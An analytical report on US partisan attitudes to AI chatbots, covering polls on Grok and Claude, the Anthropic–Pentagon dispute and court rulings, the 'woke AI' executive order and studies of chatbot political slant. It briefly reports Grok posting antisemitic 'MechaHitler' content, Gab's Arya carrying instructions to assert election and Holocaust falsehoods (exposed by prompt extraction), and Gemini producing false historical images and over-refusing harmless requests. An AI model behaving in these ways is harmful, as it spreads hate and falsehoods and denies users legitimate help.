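Few Americans had used Grok or Claude when Pew asked in February. Some 44% had ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). Most people's opinions of Grok and Claude, the two chatbots at the centre of the political argument, must therefore come largely from the news, social media and politicians.

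Republicans and Democrats are equally likely to use chatbots overall, but they could be using different ones, with Republicans on Grok and Democrats on Claude. Pew's report gives party figures only for chatbots as a whole, though its sample of about 5,100 is large enough to detect a party gap of about 2 points in the use of Grok or Claude. Most polls are much smaller. A survey of 1,000 people would include about 80 Grok users and 60 Claude users, too few to say much about their politics.

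EMI Research Solutions' *Who Knows Generative AI* (2026) comes closest to breaking down chatbot use by party, though it measures familiarity instead. In August, 19% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats were very or extremely familiar with Claude. The figures were 18% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats for Grok, and 42% and 43% for ChatGPT. These differences are smaller than one would expect if partisans had begun to choose their own side's chatbot.

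However, EMI, a market-research firm, gives no sample size, and its results vary widely between its panels of respondents. Familiarity with ChatGPT ranged from 26% in one panel to 55% in another. A 3-point difference between the parties could easily reflect which panels the Republicans came from.

Gender could also create a party gap. Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini, Copilot* (2026) reports that 11% of men and 4% of women use Grok, and 9% of men and 4% of women use Claude. In EMI's survey, 21% of men and 10% of women were very or extremely familiar with Grok. If about 60% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats are men, as is roughly true among workers, gender alone would make the share with that level of familiarity 1.5 points higher among Republicans, which is half of the gap EMI found.

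Pew finished interviewing four days before Trump's order. Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) reports that by 3 March, Claude was top of Apple's US charts, and uninstalls of ChatGPT had surged after OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Download figures don't record users' party, so they can't show whether Democrats were switching in protest, and publicity alone can lead people to download an app. Even after the surge, Verasight's June survey found that only 9% of people who had heard of at least one AI tool had used Claude in the past 30 days, and 8% had used Grok.

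### Why Democrats use AI more at work

The evidence on AI use at work is much better, although it is not broken down by chatbot. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) analyses 34,749 responses from 17,369 workers to Gallup polls in 2024 and 2025. Between the spring of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, the share who used AI in their jobs daily or a few times a week rose from 13.2% to 27.8% among Democrats and from 9.6% to 22.5% among Republicans. The gap grew from 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points, although use grew slightly faster proportionally among Republicans.

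Averaged over all the surveys, the gap was 4.8 points, and most of it disappears when Bloom and Makridis control for education. In their sample, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree. Graduates were 16.2 points more likely to use AI often than people who had not been to college. People with some college education but no college degree were 5.3 points more likely to, and they made up 23% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans. The difference in degrees should therefore put Democrats ahead by 27% of 16.2, or about 4.4 points, and the difference in partial college education should reduce that lead by about 0.4. Together these would account for 4.0 of the 4.8 points, and the remaining 0.8 could be chance.

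Occupation and industry also matter. When Bloom and Makridis compared workers in the same broad occupation and industry who were also similar in education, age, sex, race and family circumstances, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use AI often. The difference is barely statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the Democratic lead disappeared than that it reversed.

Democrats as a group do have more experience with AI at work, which is the gap found before the controls are applied. A Democratic accountant probably has more use for AI than a Republican electrician, whatever either thinks of it. But the result after the controls counts against the idea that Republicans avoid AI at work for political reasons. Bloom and Makridis had thought this possible because other research had found that people in both parties see popular chatbots as leaning left.

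Democrats became more worried about AI in the same period in which they were using it more than Republicans, so greater use evidently does not make a party fonder of the technology. Democrats also did not feel much more threatened in their own jobs. Bloom and Makridis found that 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought AI or other technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could be chance. In Pew's 2026 figures, the parties were 7 points apart on whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country. The parties may disagree mostly about jobs in the economy as a whole, where people depend more on what they hear from others.

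These results have some limits. Bloom and Makridis counted independents with the party they had last named, and left out people who had only ever called themselves independents. Their data also end before 2026, when Anthropic had a public fight with a Republican administration.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In that dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded broader military access to Claude, and Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Polls taken before and after Trump's order found very different party gaps. The table gives the percentage in each party who chose the answer more favourable to the company or companies.

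| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF, 25 February | Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how their products are used | 73 | 65 | 8 |
| Same | AI companies should be allowed to restrict use, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | 58 | 43 | 15 |
| Same, only people aware of the dispute | Penalising Anthropic is government overreach | 57 | 39 | 18 |
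| Same | Oppose using emergency laws to make AI companies comply | 57 | 29 | 28 |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | Side with Anthropic over Hegseth | 78 | 14 | 64 |

The first four rows come from *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for it. The parties were close on the general principle. They differed more when the question set company limits against giving the military full access "to ensure national security", and more still on forcing companies to comply. The same people answered all of these questions on the same day, so changes in the news cannot explain why the party gap varied.

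The gap between the parties could also arise without party cues. Someone who believes that companies have a duty to prevent misuse may still think that national defence comes first, and this view is probably more common among Republicans. The parties were much closer on how the military should use AI. In each party, 81% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

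At that point, only 12% of Americans had heard a lot about the dispute, and 56% had heard not much or nothing at all. Even Republicans who were aware of it were split, with 44% calling it necessary for national security to penalise Anthropic and 39% calling it overreach. In Zaller's terms, few people had yet received a message about the dispute, so one could still have a considerable effect.

Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found a 64-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for Anthropic. Among Democrats, 78% sided with Anthropic and 4% with Hegseth, while among Republicans, 14% sided with Anthropic and 62% with Hegseth. Independents favoured Anthropic by 60% to 17%. Change Research says support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", which is hard to reconcile with the Republican figures.

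Support for the company was 29 points lower among Republicans and 20 points higher among Democrats in the survey that included the names. The two surveys also differ in several other ways, so the names may not account for all of these differences.

The two polls worded their questions differently. ITIF's question about limits mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which many Republicans dislike. Change Research said that Anthropic's rules limit military uses "to prevent misuse", and that Hegseth thought AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. It also asked people to take a side in a conflict, whereas ITIF asked what companies should be allowed to do. A Republican could think companies should generally be allowed to set limits, but that Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, was wrong to do so. Several Trump voters told Change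 Research roughly this.

**Date.** Morning Consult interviewed people two days before Trump's order, and Change Research began its survey nine days after it. In between, Republicans who followed the news could learn that their president opposed Anthropic. Anthropic sued the government while Change Research's survey was under way, which gave people another reason to see the matter as a fight between two sides.

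Of the differences between the two polls, the sample matters least. Morning Consult surveyed adults and Change Research surveyed registered voters. In a March poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI rules, 78% of adults were voters. If the share is similar among Republicans, and 14% of the voters among them side with the company, support among all Republican adults could be at most 33% even if every non-voter supported it, which is still below the 43% ITIF found.

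That leaves the wording, including the names, and the events of those two weeks as possible explanations. Another poll suggests that the events alone were not enough. On 6–8 March, a week after Trump's order, the polling firm Data for Progress asked 1,251 likely voters whether the government should be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing Americans' personal data. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 66% said it should not, including 52% of Republicans. Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance, and the question was about personal data, a more sympathetic case than military operations. Even so, about half of Republicans sided with AI companies against the government when the question didn't name Anthropic or Hegseth.

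Anthropic's name alone may not have widened the party gap much either. Before Trump's order, ITIF's question about penalising Anthropic had a party gap of 18 points, close to the 15 points for its question about AI companies in general, although the Anthropic question counted only people who were aware of the dispute. The large gap appeared when a question presented a senior Republican as the company's opponent. This fits Barber and Pope's experiments with Trump's positions. It also fits a dislike of Hegseth among Democrats, which could raise Anthropic's figure even among people who know nothing else about the company.

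A pollster could test this directly by asking half of a sample about "an AI company" and "the military" and the other half about Anthropic and Hegseth, with everything else the same. Change Research came fairly close by asking the same voters one question with names and one without. The question without names asked what should happen if a private AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. Of all voters, 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise and 17% said the military should be able to use the technology regardless. On the question with names, 47% chose Anthropic and 31% chose Hegseth. But Change Research's summary gives the split by party only for the question with names, and the two would be hard to compare even with both splits because the question with names did not offer a compromise.

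The restrictions themselves remained popular. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 66% of adults said the military should adopt safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight, and 18% said it should not. The group's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco) also reports that 75% want meaningful human judgment in decisions about lethal force. These questions are about rules for the military, so a person could support the rules and still object to a company imposing them.

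*Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) reports that in spoken interviews, people from both parties praised Anthropic's refusal. This may be true, but the report gives no count, and everyone it quotes praising the company is a Democrat. Slingshot also described the refusal to interviewees, without naming Trump or Hegseth, just before asking what they thought of AI in war.

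### Anthropic after the spring

By June, Anthropic and the government were in another public dispute, over the safety of a new model. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 30% of adults trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. Democrats also trusted the government more, even though Trump was president.

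Democrats' support for Anthropic in March seems more likely to have reflected support for limits on the military, or opposition to Hegseth, than loyalty to the company, because they did not back it again in June. On disputes over AI safety in general, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought the government should have the final say. Only 9% of all adults thought AI companies propose regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they do so mainly to benefit themselves.

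The June question differs from the March one in nearly every respect, including an explicit option for people who had not followed the story, so it cannot show that Democrats had become less favourable towards Anthropic. Harris's next ratings would be better evidence, because they could be compared with the 1-point gap from a survey that was mostly complete before Trump's order.

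## The public record: how models came to be called woke or based

"Woke" began as African American slang for being alert to racial injustice. Critics of left-wing ideas about race, sex and gender now use it as an insult for those ideas, particularly when they think an institution is pushing them on people. When these critics call a chatbot woke, they usually mean its developer has trained it to favour such ideas over accurate or even-handed answers.

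"Based" is a compliment that means roughly the opposite of "woke". The rapper Lil B popularised it around 2010 as a word for being yourself without caring what others think, and the online right later adopted it for people who voice unpopular, usually right-wing opinions without apology. A based chatbot gives answers that other chatbots soften or refuse to give.

Speeches, posts and official documents show who used each word, when, and of what, but not whether voters took it up.

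### Complaints about answers

In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Musk warned on Twitter that training AI to be woke, which he equated with training it to lie, was a deadly danger. He had helped found OpenAI and later left its board. The complaints that followed were about particular answers. In January 2023, a writer for the conservative magazine National Review reported that ChatGPT had declined to write a story in which Trump beat Joe Biden in 2020, but had written one in which Hillary Clinton beat Trump in 2016. Soon afterwards, users shared screenshots in which it wrote a poem admiring Biden but declined to write one admiring Trump. That February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that ChatGPT had shortcomings on bias.

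Swapping one politician's name for another in a request is a sensible way to look for bias. But a chatbot can respond differently to the same request from one day to the next, and people tend to post screenshots of the responses that annoy them. Also, much of what they called woke was a chatbot refusing a request rather than expressing a left-wing opinion.

Google gave the critics a stronger example in February 2024. When people asked Gemini for pictures of historical figures, it produced Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, a female pope and Founding Fathers who were not white. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious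 than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature only in late August.

People could dispute the cause in ChatGPT's case, but here the developer confirmed that its own choices had produced false pictures. Raghavan described a careless adjustment, though, not a plan to rewrite history.

### Chatbots sold as based

In February 2023 Musk posted a meme that set "Based AI" against "Woke AI", and in April he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". xAI released Grok that November, promising that it would answer "spicy" questions that most other chatbots reject. Within weeks, some of its first users complained that Grok was woke too, which suggests that a chatbot does not automatically take on its owner's politics. Musk said that the training data was to blame, because the internet was full of "woke nonsense",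 and that Grok would get better.

Gab, a social network popular with the far right, launched a set of chatbots in early 2024, including one called Arya. Users soon got Arya to reveal its instructions, which told it to believe that the 2020 election was rigged and that accounts of the Holocaust were exaggerated. Critics of woke AI accuse developers of building political conclusions into their models, and Gab did this by writing far-right ones directly into Arya's instructions.

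Grok's worst episode came on 8 July 2025, days after Musk announced that xAI had improved it. Its account on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts, and apologised on 12 July. The company blamed a code change, live for about 16 hours, that had restored old instructions. One of them described Grok as "maximally based", using a term that had begun as a slang compliment. xAI put more of the blame on instructions not to worry about offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the posts Grok was replying to. Outsiders cannot check which instruction had the most effect.

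Two days after the apology, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. At that point the administration was treating the makers of Claude and Grok alike.

### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed an executive order on "woke" AI on 23 July 2025, 15 days after Grok's posts. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), uses the word "woke" only in its title. The body is about "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which Trump defines broadly enough to cover distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating who appears in images, and building in concepts such as unconscious bias.

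The order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. This matches the Gemini episode, though Trump does not name Google. Another model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements while making them for other races. A third gave an answer saying that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. All three examples are complaints from the right, and none involves Grok's posts.

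Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that developers have built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
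- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

For the last exception, Trump told the budget office to let companies meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents, such as the standing instructions they give a model. A company could therefore satisfy that part of the rule by publishing a slant instead of removing it, though its model would still have to be neutral and truthful.

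The order binds the heads of federal agencies and affects companies only through their federal contracts. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate what AI models do in the private market. But a developer that sells much the same model to all its customers might still change it for all of them to meet the federal terms.

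Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the instructions for carrying out the order on 11 December 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the second principle without the words "such as DEI", so it reads as a rule against dogma of any kind. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The instructions lapse after two years unless the budget office extends them.

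A company must give an agency at least its acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, guidance for users, and a way to send complaints. For more sensitive uses, such as chatbots that serve the public, an agency can also request, for example, the model's standing instructions, the results of the company's own bias tests, or a list of changes made to comply with the laws of any government other than the federal one. Vought set no standard test or passing score. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting companies evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems right, since an agency that relies on a company's own tests is unlikely to find a slant that the company missed or chose to leave out. Agencies also moved at their own pace, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) issued a department-wide policy in May, two months after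 the deadline.

Two details of the memo are relevant to what later happened to Anthropic. Its requirements do not apply to national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow them there. Vought also treated acceptable use policies, which set out the appropriate and inappropriate uses of a developer's model, as routine paperwork. Neither the order nor the memo treats such limits as a form of ideological bias.

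### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could extend the idea well beyond government purchasing. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which a company might be deceiving its customers if it secretly steers its AI towards an ideological goal. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*, the reasoning is that consumers reasonably assume a chatbot is meant to give them an accurate answer, so a developer can mislead them by not disclosing that it has set the chatbot up to pursue something else. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The developer would have to tell users clearly that the system is not designed to give the best answer possible.

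The FTC's theory covers more than wokeness. The agency's examples of other goals include avoiding controversial topics and limiting a company's legal exposure, which most chatbots do to some extent. On its face, the theory would apply equally to a company that advertised its chatbot as truth-seeking and secretly instructed it to favour the right.

However, the commission's example was a law in a Democratic state, Colorado's AI act, which can make companies liable for discriminatory results. The FTC (2026) argued that the act appears to coerce companies into altering answers to advance the state's ideological objectives. The complaint about "woke AI" had thus become an argument against state regulation. The commission added that federal rules override such a law where the two conflict, which is called preemption.

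Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that, in practice, the commission also has no test that separates an honest mistake from deliberate steering. The commission voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and took public comments until 31 July. By early December it had not adopted a final version.

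### How "woke" came to mean limits on military use

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to benefit itself and hold back competitors. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had just published an essay about fearing what AI might become. Sacks called this fear-mongering and blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI laws that he said hurt start-ups. Within days he also accused Anthropic of trying to bring in woke AI through Democratic states such as California. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company agreed with the administration on much of AI policy, and that the California safety law it had backed exempted smaller firms. Sacks still used "woke" to mean slanted answers, but he was criticizing Anthropic's lobbying rather than anything Claude had written.

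The meaning of "woke" changed in January 2026. A model could now count as woke because its developer restricted what the military could do with it, even if its answers were neutral. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put permission for "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". In a speech at Musk's company SpaceX three days later, Hegseth said that the department's AI would "not be woke" and that it would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". He also announced that Grok was coming to the military's networks.

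Anthropic had been negotiating over such limits since the previous autumn. It agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both had been in its terms for the Pentagon from the start, including when the department gave it a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let the government compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

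Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then posted an order on X barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. He accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded a good deal of AI safety work. Both men's complaint was about who decides how the military uses Claude, and neither cited a slanted answer from it.

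The two meanings share an objection to a San Francisco company deciding what people can ask for, which critics of ChatGPT raised in 2023 and Hegseth raised about another company. But a ban on fully autonomous weapons applies whoever is president, unlike a refusal to write a poem about one politician, which treats the two parties differently. The wider meaning is more worrying for AI safety because it could attach a party label to human control over lethal force, which voters in both parties supported in ITIF's poll.

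There is no good evidence that voters have come to see limits on weapons as woke. The Republicans who sided with Hegseth in March may have done so only because he spoke for the military.

### What each side argued

Making the administration's case, Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints, and that Anthropic was trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. On this view, the law already limits what the military may do, and a supplier should not add its own limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more moderate argument. It accepts that a company may criticise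 the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether an essential tool will work when the military needs it.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI made things possible that existing law had not anticipated, so "all lawful uses" would permit too much. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer partly answers the charge that Anthropic sought a veto, since the Pentagon could leave rather than accept Anthropic's terms. But the administration's worry is harder to dismiss if Claude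 was better than the alternatives, as Hegseth's own praise suggested.

The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company's conduct had become "increasingly hostile". He did not use "woke" or "radical left" as grounds. His warning of "hidden biases or backdoors" is the closest the quoted passages come to the old complaint about slanted answers.

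### The designation in court

The Pentagon relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic challenged their use in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. There was very little evidence that Anthropic could sabotage Claude. The company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

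Lin also thought the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security days before declaring it a threat. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but did not accept that it could punish the company for its criticism.

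The Pentagon won the other case, before the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a military conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and within the contract. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, whatever its motives.

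The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, since they concern different laws. Both judges could also be right about the technology, because a model that Anthropic cannot alter after delivery might still have been trained beforehand to refuse some requests. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the Pentagon, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

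Neither the judges nor Anthropic's supporters divided neatly by party. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but a Republican president also appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. Henderson wrote that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The court filings listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* include briefs supporting the company from the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. A Republican following the case closely would have found people to trust on both sides, though far more people will have seen Trump's post than a legal brief.

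Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on the request by early December.

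## Tests of political slant, and what a partisan label does to users

Researchers have tested claims that chatbots are "woke" or "based" in two main ways. Some show the answers to ordinary readers and ask which party the answers favour, which gives the perceived slant. Others score the answers by a fixed method, such as a political quiz, which gives the measured slant. Most tests of either kind find that leading chatbots lean left, which gives some support to critics of woke AI. But the size of the lean depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions, and Grok, which Musk promoted as the alternative, has often leaned left too.

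### What readers see without the names

In May 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published a study of perceived slant. They asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 political topics, including school vouchers and birthright citizenship. They then showed Americans pairs of answers and asked about their partisan slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. In all, 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments. Because the answers did not carry the models' names, respondents could not judge ChatGPT by its reputation or Grok by Musk's politics.

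Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. The average slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models could not be distinguished from neutral.

Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven of the eight. Republican suspicion of the technology industry therefore can't explain the whole result. Democrats had no obvious reason to find fault with answers that suited them, and people usually notice the other side's bias more easily than their own side's.

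One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and readers saw it as left-leaning. A Google model that the researchers had told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree.

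Across the study, this kind of instruction reduced the slant readers saw, particularly among Republicans, and made readers trust the answers more. A company could add such an instruction without retraining its model. But the neutral answers also used more words like "complex" and "careful", so readers may have been responding partly to a cautious tone.

*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports a repeat of the exercise with the main models available in late summer 2025. Readers rated Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only model they did not rate as noticeably left-leaning. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. Readers in both parties, and independents, rated answers they considered unslanted higher in quality than answers slanted towards their own side. Hall takes this as a sign that Americans do not want a chatbot that merely agrees with them. But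 a reader who likes an answer will probably call it both good and fair, so the two ratings could go together even if people do enjoy agreement.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They took 200 questions on 20 issues from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected answers from five models. They also had GPT write a liberal answer, a conservative answer and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. Each of 7,434 people gave their position on four issues and rated one randomly chosen answer on each, without being told its source. The table shows average approval, from 0 (everyone strongly disapproved) to 1 (everyone strongly approved).

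| Answer | People on the liberal side | People on the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, usual answer | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT, liberal answer | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| GPT, conservative answer | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| GPT, balanced answer | 0.69 | 0.68 |

People preferred an answer that took their side, but only by about 0.06 over a balanced one. A company that wanted customers from both parties would lose little by being balanced. But the gap varied by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one, apparently because some people object to any mention of the other side.

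The deliberately liberal answer had a gap of 0.28 between the two sides, compared with 0.12 for GPT's usual answer and 0.06 for Claude's. These models lean left on this measure, but much less than the deliberately liberal answer.

Grok had almost no gap, mainly because liberals liked it less than the other models. Conservatives gave it 0.60, the same as GPT, and gave Claude 0.64. Each of these averages probably rests on well over a thousand ratings, so the difference between Claude and Grok is unlikely to be due to chance. When the names were hidden, conservatives slightly preferred Claude, from the company that Trump called radical left, to Grok, from Musk's company. Stray and colleagues tested a version of Grok that does not reason before it answers, which may have lowered its ratings from both sides.

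### Scores, quizzes and a 30-word limit

Anthropic published its own test in November 2025. It measured whether a model treats the two sides alike, which was the issue in the complaint about ChatGPT's poems for Biden and Trump. The company gave each model pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as to argue for each party's approach to healthcare. Claude judged whether the model answered both requests equally thoroughly and willingly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

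Hall objects that companies should not grade themselves and that AI models' ratings of slant often differ from human readers' ratings. Anthropic scored two competitors above its own models, so the scores do not look like simple self-promotion. But if Claude has a blind spot, it would also affect Claude's grading. A model can also help both sides equally and still lean left when asked for its own view, so a high score on this test is compatible with the readers' ratings.

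Political quizzes test a chatbot's slant by asking for its own views. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at the think tank Brookings gave two of these quizzes to seven chatbots. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements and places people on an economic scale and a social one. The Pew Research Center's 16-question quiz sorts people into groups that run from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question three times and pressed up to five times if a chatbot refused. Most mainstream chatbots eventually answered and scored left of centre. Gemini kept refusing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused.

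Two chatbots from conservative social networks show how hard it can be to produce a different result. Gab's Arya was placed in the most conservative group on Pew's quiz and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, but it changed its answer between attempts on 42.5% of the questions. Truth Search, from Trump's Truth Social, cited a handful of conservative outlets but was still classified as "outsider left". Its makers seem to have changed its sources without changing its slant much.

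The Washington Post's June 2026 test drew more attention. The Post asked six models political questions, required 30-word answers, and had a reporter score whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer, as reported in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
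|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80 | 3 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 70 | 7 | 23 |
| Gab's Arya | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| Claude | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| Grok | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| Gemini | 7 | 0 | 93 |

The OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.5 and the Google model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Only one of GPT-5.5's answers gave the right-leaning position alone, and Mediaite's figures put that at 3% of its answers. The test therefore had about 30 questions, and each one moved a model's result by about 3 percentage points.

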